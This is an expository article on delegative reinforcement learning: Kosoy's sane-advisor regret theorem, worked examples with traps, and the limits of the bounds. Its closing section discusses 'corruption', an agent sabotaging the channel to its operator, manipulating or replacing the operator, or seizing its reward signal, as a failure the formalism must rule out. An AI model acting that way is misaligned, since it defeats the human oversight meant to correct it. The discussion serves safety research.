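# How good an advisor must be to support guarantees in reinforcement learning

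## Learning with an advisor and the problem of irreversible mistakes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting. The agent is usually a program, sometimes one that controls a machine. At each step it observes its situation, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new situation. Over many steps it has to learn which actions lead to more reward. In the simplest setting it does this alone, by trial and error. Some agents also have an advisor that can choose actions for them. The advisor may be a human operator, an older controller or another trained model.

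A guarantee in reinforcement learning is a proof that an algorithm will earn nearly as much reward as some standard in every environment of a given class. Such proofs fail for an agent on its own when a single mistake can be irreversible. An advisor can make them possible again, but only if the advisor's behaviour has certain properties, and researchers have proposed several quite different ones.

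### States, policies and regret

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state (or for each action in a state), and a transition rule that gives the probability of each possible next state after the agent acts. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, presents the MDP as a simplification in which the agent's observation reveals the full state of the environment.

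*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) uses the example of a robot helicopter learning to fly. Its state might be its height, speed and tilt, and its actions might be the settings of the controls. Its reward might be 1 for every second it stays on course. The helicopter starts without the transition probabilities. If it had them, it could compute the best behaviour and would have nothing to learn.

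A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its support in a state is the set of actions it takes with positive probability in that state. If a pilot pulls the wrong lever one time in a million, pulling that lever is still in the support of the pilot's policy.

To compare policies, one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards. The usual device is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 whose powers shrink the later rewards. The value of policy π from state s is the expected discounted sum

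V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

and the Q-value Q(s, a) is the same expectation for an agent that takes action a first and follows π from then on. An optimal policy has the highest value in every state at once, and V\* and Q\* stand for its value and Q-value. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the sum stays finite for bounded rewards and γ below 1, even if the task never ends.

The discount factor also determines how far ahead the agent looks. If every reward is 1, the discounted sum is 1/(1−γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. Ji and Li (2023), in *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time*, follow common usage and call this number the effective horizon. This measure is rough, because the first 100 steps carry only about 63% of the total weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter definition, the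 number of steps needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the weight. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that is 459 steps. Under both definitions the horizon grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so in the discounted setting a γ close to 1 corresponds to a long task.

The difference V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) is the value lost by taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards. For most mistakes, this loss stays bounded however long the task is. A helicopter that drifts off course for three seconds loses about three units of reward, whether it has a minute or a year of flying ahead. A crash loses all the reward that would have followed, so the loss grows in proportion to the horizon. A trap is a state, such as the wreck after a crash, from which long-run value can no longer be recovered. A safe action loses no long-run value, meaning that the share of the total it loses shrinks to zero as γ approaches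 1. The set of safe actions in state s is A0(s). A safe action can still be a poor one, such as hovering for a second without purpose.

Regret is the expected value the learner loses relative to some comparison policy. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) compares the learner with the optimal policy for the same environment, starting from the same initial state, and counts every mistake made while learning. Theorists want regret to be sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than the horizon, so that the share of reward lost tends to zero as the task gets longer. Linear regret means the learner keeps losing a fixed share no matter how long the task is.

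### Two environments that no learner can handle

Kosoy uses two small environments to show why sublinear regret is impossible without further assumptions. In the first, the agent begins in state s1. Action a gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent in s1. Action b moves it to state s2, where every action gives a reward of 0 forever. The second environment is the same except that a and b are swapped. The agent knows it is in one of the two, but not which.

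Let p be the probability that the agent's first action is a. This probability is the same in both environments because the agent has not yet seen anything that distinguishes them. The agent falls into the trap on its first action with probability 1−p in the first environment and p in the second. Suppose that γ = 0.99 and that the fatal step gives no reward. An agent that falls then loses 100, the whole value of the task. The expected regret is therefore at least 100(1−p) in the first environment and at least 100p in the second. These add up to at least 100, so the regret is at least 50 in one of the environments. Replacing 100 with 1/(1−γ) shows that, for every horizon, the regret is at least half the horizon in one of the two environments. No algorithm can do better than a coin toss here, even with more computing power or better statistics.

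After one step, the agent knows exactly which environment it is in, but it can get this evidence only by taking an action it cannot undo.

Avoiding unknown actions doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the agent has a familiar action that gives a reward of ½ per step forever and an untried action that leads to a reward of either 1 or 0 per step forever. Compared with the better choice, the agent loses ½ per step if it avoids the untried action in the good case or takes it in the bad case. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call their version of this problem "Heaven or Hell", because the agent can't ignore an action that might lead to paradise but can't risk one that might lead to disaster.

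Real tasks are seldom as symmetrical as this example and usually offer some hint of where the danger lies, but such a hint is knowledge that the agent did not gain by trying actions. Kosoy concludes that the problem "clearly cannot be overcome without using prior knowledge about the environment", and that the practical difficulty is getting the knowledge people already have into the algorithm. One can write it down as a formal specification, which is hard for anything complex or partly intuitive, or have a person available to advise the agent.

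How much an advisor helps depends on what we can assume about it. If the advisor takes only safe actions, the puzzle becomes trivial. The agent lets the advisor act once and then repeats that action forever, so it has zero regret and asks for help only once. If the advisor chooses at random, the agent is no better off than it would be without one.

### Assuming the danger away

Most reinforcement learning theory does without an advisor by assuming away the problem of irreversible mistakes. The most common assumption is that the environment has no traps. Moldovan and Abbeel call an MDP ergodic if a suitable policy can lead the agent from any state to any other or, informally, if "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Under this assumption, an agent can explore freely. The R-MAX algorithm, for instance, gives the agent an imaginary bonus, equal to the highest possible reward, for transitions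 it doesn't yet know well, which leads it to try them. In Kosoy's pair of environments, the same bonus draws the agent towards the trap as readily as towards anything else.

Moldovan and Abbeel complain that authors present ergodicity as a harmless technicality, although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems because most physical systems would break before the agent had explored very much. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a weaker condition that is enough for some purposes: from every state, the agent can get back to the states that the optimal policy keeps visiting. But an agent can't escape from a fatal state, so this weaker condition still fails for the helicopter. Moldovan and Abbeel instead allow only policies from which the agent could still return home with a chosen probability. This again requires prior knowledge, in the form of beliefs that link one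 state to another, so that the agent can learn about a danger before reaching it.

The other common way is to reset the agent. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) and *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (2014) both divide the agent's life into episodes of fixed length and add up the loss over the episodes. Suppose the agent is returned to s1 after every 100 steps and tries a in the first episode. If a is fatal, the agent loses 100 and takes b from then on. Over a thousand episodes, the loss is 0.1% of the available reward, so the regret bound looks excellent. This is a fair way to measure performance in a board game, or wherever a faithful simulator exists. Kosoy's counterexamples are a spaceship and a surgical operation, in cases where no simulation captures every detail. In those cases, the agent gets only one episode. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024),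 in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, add that a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet situations that were not in its controlled training.

A third way around the problem is to define regret so that it ignores the lasting effects of past mistakes. Ji and Li study an agent that runs once, without resets. At each step they compare the value of the agent's current policy with the optimal value *from the agent's current state*, and they sum these differences. Once the agent has fallen into s2, both values are 0, so it incurs no further regret. After a million steps in the trap, its total regret is still the 100 from the first step. This measure is reasonable for studying how quickly an algorithm learns, which is Ji and Li's aim, but low regret in this sense guarantees almost nothing about safety. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and their co-authors describe the approach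 as defining regret relative to prior errors, and they point out that it counts an agent that has entered Hell as a success.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider agents whose value approaches the best still attainable in any environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent must keep trying everything, because it can never rule out that some neglected course of action has become the best one. They prove that, unless the true environment offers near-maximal reward forever, with probability 1 every event either happens or at some point becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, this means that the agent ends up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it could not bring about its own destruction. The theorem concerns a very demanding notion of optimality, and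 an agent with a less demanding goal can avoid this outcome. They propose that the agent instead aim to approach the performance of a mentor, who does the exploring.

### How advice reaches the learner

According to Kosoy, the idea of an agent that requests an action comes from Clouse, who called it "ask for help" in 1997. In Kosoy's formal version, the agent has one extra action, delegation, which lets the advisor pick an ordinary action. The advisor's choice affects the environment exactly as if the agent had made it, and the agent observes both the action and the state that follows. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and their co-authors change one detail by letting the agent see what the mentor would do in the current state and then choose its own action, so it can consult the mentor without obeying. In both versions the agent decides when to ask, so it must be able to recognise its own ignorance before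 it acts.

In a demonstration, by contrast, the teacher carries out the task, often before the agent has done anything, and the agent learns from the record. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) distinguishes demonstration from advice on the grounds that only a demonstrator has to perform the task. Delegation has features of both, because the advisor performs the task for a single step. A demonstration also shows only the states that the teacher visited, so a learner that strays from them has no example to follow.

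With intervention, the advisor rather than the agent decides when help is needed. Plaut, Zhu and Russell mention a robotic vehicle whose human driver can take over in an emergency. The vehicle need not know that it is in trouble, but the driver has to notice in time. Timing also matters for the advice that Najar and Chetouani classify as feedback, where a person grades the agent's last action or says what the right one would have been. If that action led into a trap, the correction comes too late for this agent, though it may help the next one. Guidance, their term for advice about future actions, doesn't have this problem.

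An advisor can also estimate values. Najar and Chetouani list constraints on action values among the kinds of advice in the literature, and Plaut, Zhu and Russell describe an algorithm by Maillard and colleagues (2019) that asks for rollouts, which are trial continuations from the current state. An advisor's actions show what it prefers but may show nothing about how bad the alternatives are, whereas value estimates can cover the alternatives too. However, an advisor may act sensibly and still estimate values poorly, so a theorem that relies on the estimates must also assume something about their accuracy.

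An agent that always asks its advisor what to do will perform exactly as well as the advisor but never learn to act alone. Useful theorems therefore bound both the regret and the number of requests for advice. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and their co-authors require both to grow more slowly than the length of the task. They measure regret against the advisor's policy, while Kosoy measures it against the optimal policy. Possible assumptions about the advisor also vary. One can assume that it never acts ruinously and sometimes acts optimally, that its performance is worth matching, that it acts well from whatever state the learner has reached, or only that good behaviour has a reasonable probability under its policy. Which of these properties must a theorem assume, and what guarantee does the learner get in return?

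## The view that an advisor must avoid ruin and sometimes act optimally

In delegative reinforcement learning, Kosoy assumes that the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-run value and that, in every state, it takes a long-run optimal action with at least some small probability. Its other actions can be wasteful, so it may earn far less than the best possible reward. Kosoy proves that an agent can still use such an advisor to come close to the best possible reward, while asking for help on a vanishing share of its steps.

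Kosoy began with a much stricter requirement, that the advisor's most likely action be the optimal one. In that earlier setting, only the advisor could see the rewards. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017) lets the agent see them too, which makes the weaker requirement possible.

### What makes an advisor sane

Suppose an agent is in a state s1, where the reward is 1 per step. Action a keeps the agent in s1. Action b sends it to a state s2, where the reward is 0 and every action leads back to s1. Action c sends it to a trap where the reward is 0 forever.

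Kosoy multiplies every value by 1−γ, so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1 for any discount factor γ. On this scale, the three actions have these Q-values.

| Action in s1 | Q-value | At γ = 0.99 | Limit as γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (stay) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b (waste a step) | 1 − γ(1−γ) | 0.9901 | 1 |
| c (enter the trap) | 1 − γ | 0.01 | 0 |

The safe actions, A0(s), are those with the highest limit, here a and b. The Blackwell optimal actions, A\*(s), are those with the highest Q-value for every γ close enough to 1. Only a qualifies, because b's Q-value is always slightly lower.

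Kosoy's definition uses both sets. For a number ε between 0 and 1, an advisor's policy υ is ε-sane for an environment if, in every state s,

(i) supp υ(s) ⊆ A0(s), and

(ii) υ(a | s) > ε for some action a in A\*(s).

In words, every action the advisor might take is safe (the safety condition), and the advisor takes some Blackwell optimal action with probability above ε (the optimality condition).

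Suppose the advisor in the example plays a with probability 0.1 and b with probability 0.9 in s1, and acts at random elsewhere. Each step in s1 earns 1 and is followed by an average of 0.9 steps in s2, so the advisor averages 1/1.9, or about 0.53 per step. Always playing a would earn nearly twice as much. The advisor never plays c and plays a with probability 0.1, so it is ε-sane for every ε below 0.1. Its random behaviour in s2 and in the trap satisfies both conditions because all three actions have the same effect there. This advisor would fail Kosoy's original requirement because its most likely action is b.

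The safety condition covers every action the advisor takes with positive probability, so it excludes c no matter how rarely the advisor might play it. The condition is this strict because the agent concludes that an action is safe once it has watched the advisor take it, and may then repeat that action millions of times. If the advisor played c once in a million steps, the agent would sometimes wrongly conclude that c is safe.

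The optimality condition can be much weaker because the agent can compute which action is best if it knows which actions are safe and where they lead. The advisor only has to take the best action often enough for the agent to learn that it is safe, which takes longer when ε is smaller.

But the probability can't be zero. An advisor that always played b would behave the same way whether a or c was the trap, so an agent watching it could never learn which of the two to try. In his summary of the paper in the Alignment Newsletter's *Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety*, Rohin Shah makes the general point that avoiding traps is not enough for sublinear regret, because the agent must also explore enough to find the optimal policy.

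### How the agent decides when to ask

The agent starts with a list of N hypotheses, each of which pairs a transition rule for the environment with a policy for the advisor. All the hypotheses share the same states, actions, starting state and reward for each state, so the agent knows each state's reward but not where its actions lead. Within each pair, the advisor must be ε-sane for the environment, so when the agent sees the advisor take an action, it can rule out every hypothesis in which that action destroys long-run value.

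Kosoy's algorithm is a variant of posterior sampling. A posterior sampling agent draws one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its current belief in that hypothesis, and acts for a while as if it were true, whereas R-MAX explores out of optimism. Osband, Russo and Van Roy, in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013), proved one of the first regret bounds for an algorithm that doesn't rely on optimism. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) showed that the method attains the best possible worst-case rate of regret. Both results assume that the environment resets at the start of each episode. In an environment with traps and no resets, plain posterior sampling is dangerous, because the agent may draw a hypothesis under which a fatal action looks best.

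Kosoy adds a test before each action. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Give each of the N hypotheses a probability of 1/N.
2. Draw a hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities and keep it for T steps.
3. At each step, find the action that is optimal under the drawn hypothesis. If the advisor might take this action under every hypothesis still on the list, take it. If there is even one hypothesis under which the advisor would never take it, delegate.
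4. After each step, update the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, after a delegation, the advisor's action. Remove every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.
5. After T steps, return to step 2.

The test in step 3 uses only the agent's own hypotheses about what the advisor would do, so it doesn't involve the advisor. If the agent removes the hypothesis it is currently following, then for the rest of the T steps it takes any action that the advisor might take under every remaining hypothesis. If there is no such action, it delegates.

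For example, suppose the agent has two hypotheses. Under H1, the actions work as in the table. Under H2, a and c swap roles, so c keeps the agent in s1 and a leads to the trap. In that case, the advisor plays c with probability 0.1 and b with probability 0.9. Without an advisor, the agent would have to either risk the trap by trying a or c, or play b for half the reward.

Suppose H1 is true. If the agent draws H1, it wants to play a, but it delegates because the advisor would never play a under H2. If it draws H2, it wants to play c, but it delegates because the advisor would never play c under H1. Nine times out of ten, the advisor plays b, which is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the agent learns nothing and loses one step of reward. One time in ten, the advisor plays a, which is impossible under H2. The agent then rules out H2 and, from the next draw at the latest, plays a without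 delegating. On average this takes ten delegations, and the agent loses a step of reward on nine of them.

In a noisy environment, evidence usually makes a false hypothesis less likely without ever refuting it. If the agent kept such hypotheses, it would go on delegating long after it was nearly certain of the truth. The threshold η lets the agent discard hypotheses once they are unlikely enough, with a small chance of discarding the true one.

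In a discussion below Shah's summary, Kosoy argues that the test also protects the agent from a hypothesis that predicts well for a long time and then, at a critical moment, makes a disastrous action look optimal. The advisor would never take that action under the true hypothesis, so the agent delegates, and the advisor's different action is evidence against the misleading hypothesis. This works only if the true hypothesis is on the list and still has a probability above η.

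### The regret bound

Theorem 1 in Kosoy's paper holds for any choice of η and T, provided that γ is close enough to 1. Averaged over the N hypotheses, the normalised regret is at most

C · [ ηN + t̄/T + √((1−γ)T ln N / η) + ((1−γ)T ln N / η²) · (1/ε + |A|) ].

Here |A| is the number of actions, ln is the natural logarithm and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem. Kosoy doesn't give the value of C.

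The symbol t̄ denotes the average of the value derivative over the hypotheses. An environment's value derivative is the largest rate at which the optimal normalised value of any state changes with the discount factor, over all discount factors above γ. It measures roughly how many steps of reward the agent can lose through a non-fatal mistake. In the example, the optimal values are 1 in s1, γ in s2 and 0 in the trap. Their derivatives are 0, 1 and 0, so the value derivative is 1, which matches the single step of reward that the agent loses through b. If b led to a detour of 50 steps without reward, the value derivative would be 50.

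A small η and a long T reduce the first two terms of the bound but increase the last two. The best compromise is to let η shrink in proportion to (1−γ)^(1/4) and let T grow in proportion to (1−γ)^(−1/4). All four terms then shrink at the same rate, and the result is Corollary 1. Whichever hypothesis on the list is true, the normalised regret is less than

C · (N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (t̄ + 1))^(1/4) · (1−γ)^(1/4).

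The corollary also limits the number of delegations. The probability of more than K delegations is at most C times the sum of two terms, one that shrinks like the regret and one proportional to (1−γ)^(−1/4)/K. So the number of delegations is typically of order (1−γ)^(−1/4) or less.

With a horizon of H = 1/(1−γ), the agent loses a total reward of order H^(3/4) and delegates on the order of H^(1/4) times. If the horizon becomes 16 times as long, the bound on the lost reward grows by a factor of 8, so the share of reward lost halves, and the number of delegations doubles. Regret is therefore sublinear in the horizon, which no algorithm can guarantee on its own in an environment with traps and no resets.

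An agent that always delegates does only as well as its advisor, which can be poor, as Kosoy shows with a bandit problem. A bandit is a choice among several levers, each with its own average payout, where no pull affects later ones. There are no traps, so an advisor that pulls levers at random is ε-sane for every ε below 1/|A|. If one of ten levers pays 1 and the others pay 0, an agent that always delegates to this advisor earns 0.1 per step on average, and its normalised regret is 0.9 for every horizon. The agent in the theorem instead learns which lever is best and pulls it.

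Shah asked whether the method offers any safety beyond what a person reviewing every action would provide, or whether it just makes such review take less effort. Kosoy replied that the current version more or less just reduces the effort, and that one should imagine a rather conservative reviewer.

### Why a few delegations are enough

The proof's central idea is that the agent has only a limited amount to learn and learns something from every delegation. Entropy measures the uncertainty in a belief, and for N equally likely hypotheses it is ln N. In expectation, the agent can't gain more than this much information about which hypothesis is true, however long it runs.

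The agent delegates when an action x is optimal under the hypothesis it has drawn but the advisor never takes x under some other hypothesis. Both hypotheses have a probability of at least η, since the agent removes any that fall below it. Under the drawn hypothesis, the advisor takes x with a probability above ε, so whether the advisor takes x is evidence for one hypothesis or the other. Kosoy proves that the expected information from this observation is at least of order ηε. Dividing ln N by this amount gives an expected number of delegations of order ln N/(ηε) at most.

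The same arithmetic applies to the example with two hypotheses. Each delegation has a 0.1 chance of removing all the uncertainty, so its expected information is 0.1 × ln 2. Dividing the ln 2 that the agent has to learn by this amount gives the ten delegations found above. If the advisor never took the optimal action, a delegation could yield no information and the agent might keep asking forever. The proof needs the optimality condition to rule this out.

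Delegating can also reduce reward, because the advisor may waste a step. The proof bounds this loss very conservatively, counting every interval of T steps that contains a delegation as a complete loss. It then multiplies by 1/η, because it compares the agent with one that has drawn the true hypothesis, and the agent's own chance of drawing it may be as low as η. The result is the last term of the bound.

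The agent also loses reward when it follows a false hypothesis. If it expected the same rewards from an interval whichever hypothesis was true, its policy would be optimal and it would lose nothing. Otherwise, the rewards give it information about which hypothesis is true. Kosoy shows that the expected information from an interval is at least 2η times the square of the average shortfall in reward. Since the total information is at most ln N, the total shortfall is also limited, which gives the square-root term.

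The safety condition ensures that all these losses are temporary. While the true hypothesis is on the list, the agent takes only actions that the real advisor might take, and these are safe. Safe actions preserve long-run value on average. The agent may end an interval in an inconvenient state, such as s2, but it loses at most a few steps of reward by starting the next interval there, as measured by the value derivative. About 1/((1−γ)T) intervals matter before discounting makes the rest negligible, and their losses add up to t̄/T.

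The agent might still discard the true hypothesis. If its belief in a hypothesis is below η, the chance that this hypothesis is true is also below η, because the proof averages over the same uniform distribution that the agent starts from. The agent can discard hypotheses on at most N−1 occasions, so the overall chance of discarding the true one is less than ηN. Kosoy therefore first analyses an imaginary environment in which a signal reveals the true hypothesis whenever the agent would otherwise discard it. The real agent behaves the same as the agent in this environment except with a probability below ηN, and the proof counts that case as a total loss.

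### The bound in numbers

How long must the horizon be before the corollary guarantees a normalised regret below 0.1 in the three-action example? Since C is unknown, set it to 1. Solving for the horizon gives

H = 10⁴ · N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (t̄ + 1).

With ε just below 0.1, three actions and a value derivative of 1, the last two factors are 13 and 2. For N = 2, the horizon is about 1.2×10⁷ steps, or four and a half months at one step per second. For N = 6, which covers every way of assigning the three effects to the three actions, it is about 2.2×10¹⁰ steps, or nearly 700 years at that rate. The horizon also grows with the fourth power of C.

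The agent learns much faster than the bound guarantees. At the horizon for N = 2, Kosoy's formulas give η = 0.025 and T = 40. The agent then loses nine steps of reward on average while it waits for the advisor to play a. It may lose up to twenty more if it was following H2 at that moment and plays b for the rest of the interval. The regret is therefore below 0.1 for a horizon of 300 steps, whereas the bound requires a horizon almost 40,000 times as long.

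With six hypotheses, the agent still delegates only ten times on average. Once the advisor plays b, the agent sees where b leads and can rule out four of the six hypotheses, which leaves the two-hypothesis problem. But the horizon the bound requires grows by a factor of about 1,900.

Much of this gap comes from how cautiously the proof treats delegations. With η = 0.025 and T = 40, it allows for a loss of T/η = 1,600 steps per delegation, although a delegation in this example loses at most one step. Another factor of N enters when Kosoy converts an average over the hypotheses into a guarantee for each one. The corollary proves learnability, meaning that regret tends to zero as the horizon grows, but it can't be used to estimate how much advice or time an agent would need in practice.

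### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues object that a real agent never meets exactly the same state twice, and that computing the Bayesian belief is intractable without strong assumptions such as a finite list of hypotheses. They also write that Kosoy's regret bound grows linearly with the number of states, but the bound in the 2019 paper contains N and not the number of states. An agent can apply what it learned in one state to another if its hypotheses connect the two, so a large environment isn't in itself an obstacle.

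N⁶ becomes very large if the agent knows so little that its list of N candidates must contain every possible transition rule. Even with three states, three actions and no randomness, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 such rules, so N⁶ is about 6×10²⁵.

The list must also contain a hypothesis that is correct about both the environment and the advisor, because a mistake about the advisor alone can lead the agent into a trap. Suppose that a is the trap, and that the advisor plays c with probability 0.1 and b with probability 0.9, as under H2. The agent's list contains H1 and a second hypothesis that has the correct transition rule but overrates the advisor, giving c and b a probability of 0.5 each. Each time the advisor plays b, the odds shift towards H1 by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. After seven b's in a row, the agent's belief in the second hypothesis is 1.6%, below the threshold of 2.5%, so the agent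 discards it, plays a and falls into the trap.

The chance of seven b's in a row is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Making the threshold η stricter reduces this chance only slowly, and at one in a million it is still 8%. The advisor in this case was sane, and the agent was wrong only about how often the advisor acts well.

Shah suspected that finding the right set of hypotheses is the main difficulty. Kosoy answered that any highly capable agent needs a rich set of hypotheses about the world, including the people in it, so modelling the advisor should not make choosing them much harder. Shah was not convinced. He expected far more hypotheses to fit capable behaviour than to fit behaviour that is both safe and capable, and he doubted that real systems would use an explicit list at all. Kosoy may well be right about what a capable agent needs, but a bound that grows with N guarantees very little for an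 agent with a list that rich.

The advisor's policy must also be fixed. In a given state, the advisor must choose each action with the same probability at the thousandth request as at the first, so the theorem doesn't cover a person who learns, gets tired or starts to rely on the agent.

Finally, the agent must know the discount factor in advance, because η and T depend on it. Kosoy points out that the algorithm is therefore not "anytime", meaning that setting it up for one horizon gives no guarantee for a much longer one. The discount factor must also be high enough for every hypothesis on the list. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) calls the relevant threshold the Blackwell discount factor and proves that it exists in every finite MDP. Above this threshold, every policy that is optimal for the discounted problem is also Blackwell optimal.

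The threshold can be high. Suppose an agent receives a reward of ½ per step and can switch to receiving 1 per step after 100 steps with no reward. The switch is Blackwell optimal, but it is better than staying only if γ¹⁰⁰ is above ½, which means a horizon of at least 145 steps. If even one hypothesis on the list includes such a choice, the theorem gives no guarantee for shorter horizons.

None of this shows that any real advisor is sane in Kosoy's sense. Shah calls both conditions unrealistic for a human. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* acknowledges this and adds that the safety condition is a particular problem if people want the agent to prevent catastrophes, because it assumes the advisor can already avoid all of them.

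## How far the condition of avoiding ruin can be weakened

Kosoy's theorem doesn't apply to an advisor with even a tiny chance of taking a ruinous action, and it doesn't help against a catastrophe that the advisor can't prevent. In a series of posts in 2017 and 2018, Kosoy started with a stricter condition, weakened it to sanity, and then tried to weaken it further. In the later posts, the advisor may become unreliable in some states, fall short of the best policy, or even fail at the task people want the agent to do. Kosoy also found an environment outside finite MDPs in which sane advice isn't enough.

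### When the agent can't see the reward

The series starts with *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Its agent doesn't know the environment or the reward, and can learn about the reward only by watching the advisor, who knows both. The environments are more general than MDPs because the next observation can depend on the whole history of actions and observations.

With values normalised as in the later theorem, the loss of an action is L(h, a) = V\*(h) − Q\*(h, a), the share of the task's total value that the action gives up. For a positive number β, an advisor's policy υ is strictly β-rational if, for every history and action,

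υ(a | h) ≤ exp(−β · L(h, a)) · max_b υ(b | h).

The advisor's most likely action must therefore have a loss of zero, and the probability of any other action falls exponentially with its loss.

In the earlier example, action a earns 1 per step, b wastes a step and c leads to a trap. With a horizon H of a million steps, the loss is about one millionth for b and about 1 for c. For β = 10,000, the advisor can play b up to 99% as often as a, but it can play c at most e^(−10,000) times as often as a. An advisor at the upper limit for b plays it about half the time in s1. Each step in s1 earns 1 and is followed by an average of half a step in s2, which earns nothing, so the advisor averages only about 1/1.5, or 0.67, per step. The condition therefore makes ruinous actions extremely rare but allows frequent small mistakes, as long as the best action is still the most likely.

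Kosoy proves that an agent with a countable list of hypotheses can learn from such an advisor if β grows faster than H^(2/3). For a finite list, the agent delegates whenever every action has an expected loss of at least 1/(βH^(1/3)) under its current beliefs. When it acts alone, its expected loss per step is below this threshold, which adds up to at most about H^(2/3)/β over the horizon. The proof shows that the agent delegates at most on the order of H^(2/3) times. Each delegation adds a loss of at most on the order of 1/β, because the advisor rarely takes high-loss actions, so the total loss from delegating is also at most about H^(2/3)/β. Under the condition on β, both totals vanish as the horizon grows.

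If β grows in proportion to H, the agent loses a share of the reward of order H^(−1/3), or a total of order H^(2/3). This is the rate Kosoy quotes for the inverse setting. Requiring β to grow this fast is reasonable in simple environments. When the reward depends only on the last action and observation, an advisor that chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward has a β of order H.

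In the comments, a reader asked how the agent could avoid traps when this kind of advisor takes every action with positive probability. Kosoy replied that the probability of the trap goes to zero as the horizon grows, because the advisor has to be more careful when there is more to lose. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* describes sanity as the much weaker assumption. That is true for the choice among safe actions, but sanity is slightly stricter about ruinous actions, because a sane advisor must give the trap a probability of exactly zero.

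Seeing the reward can let the agent distinguish between hypotheses that it otherwise couldn't. Suppose that action x leads to room X and action y leads to room Y, and that both actions are available in both rooms. Under one hypothesis only room X gives reward, and under the other only room Y does. An advisor that tosses a coin is sane under both hypotheses, since neither action does lasting harm and the better one has a probability of ½. If the agent can't see the reward, nothing it observes depends on which hypothesis is true, so under at least one of them it will get no more than half of the available reward. If it can see the reward, it can find out which hypothesis is true by visiting each room once.

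An agent that sees its reward therefore needs the advisor mainly to show which actions are safe. In the inverse setting, the advisor's preferences are the only evidence about the reward, so they must tend to favor better actions.

This change weakens the guarantee. Kosoy's proof for the sane advisor covers only finite MDPs, and the total loss is of order H^(3/4) instead of H^(2/3). The share of reward lost therefore halves when the horizon is 16 times as long, compared with 8 times in the inverse setting.

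The inverse setting also has a result for advisors that have only beliefs about the environment. If the agent's prior treats those beliefs as calibrated, the agent comes to do as well as the best policy, judged by the advisor's beliefs. The advisor may then lead the agent into a trap that neither suspected, but from the advisor's point of view, running the agent was still the best available plan. Kosoy has suggested a similar reading for sane advisors, although the theorem for finite MDPs doesn't yet allow it.

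### When the advisor stops being reliable

An advisor who is sensible today may not stay that way. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions sabotage of the channel between the operator and the machine, manipulation of the operator, and replacement of the operator by someone else, all of which Kosoy calls corruption. An agent might cause corruption and then follow advice that has become meaningless.

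Kosoy first assumed that the advisor avoids corruption as if the agent would minimise the reward from then on. Kosoy wrote that this "seems much too strong", because by that time the agent may know enough to continue without advice. *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* (2017) replaces the assumption with a condition on the losses implied by the advisor's behaviour. The more rarely the advisor takes an action, relative to its favourite, the larger the implied loss. Whatever policy the agent follows, the implied losses along the way must add up to at least the true losses, apart from an error that vanishes as the horizon grows.

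An advisor can therefore underrate dangers in a corrupt state if it overrated the steps that led there. Suppose the horizon is a million steps and an early corruption makes the advisor underrate every later loss by 10^(−7). The advisor must then have overrated the steps leading to it by a total of about 0.1, or a tenth of the value of the whole task. If corruption makes the advisor's behaviour completely arbitrary, it is enough that the agent can reach the corrupt state only through an action the advisor would never take.

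For agents that see their rewards, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* has a simpler version, called local sanity. It divides the states into corrupt and uncorrupt ones and places demands on the advisor only in the uncorrupt states, where the agent starts. In each of these states:

(i) every action the advisor might take is certain to lead to another uncorrupt state;

(ii) every action the advisor might take is safe;

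(iii) the advisor takes some nearly optimal action with probability above ε;

(iv) some nearly optimal action is certain to lead to another uncorrupt state.

"Nearly optimal" means that the total reward lost through the action shrinks to zero as the horizon grows, faster in (iv) than in (iii). In corrupt states, the advisor can do anything. The hypotheses can also disagree about the reward there, so the agent doesn't need to know whether a high reading on its reward signal is genuine.

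The proof replaces all the corrupt states with a single state where the reward is zero forever. A locally sane advisor is fully sane in this modified environment, so the original theorem applies. The agent does at least as well in the real environment, because no real state gives negative reward. Condition (iv) ensures that removing the corrupt states barely changes the optimal value. The regret bound is of the same order as before, and under a slightly stronger version of local sanity, Kosoy also recovers the explicit bound with N⁶.

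Condition (iv) restricts the agent's hypotheses as well as the advisor. Under every hypothesis on the list, the reward the agent can get from a corrupt state must not be much greater than what it can get from the uncorrupt ones. The theorem doesn't cover cases where taking control of the reward signal is the best long-run plan under some hypothesis.

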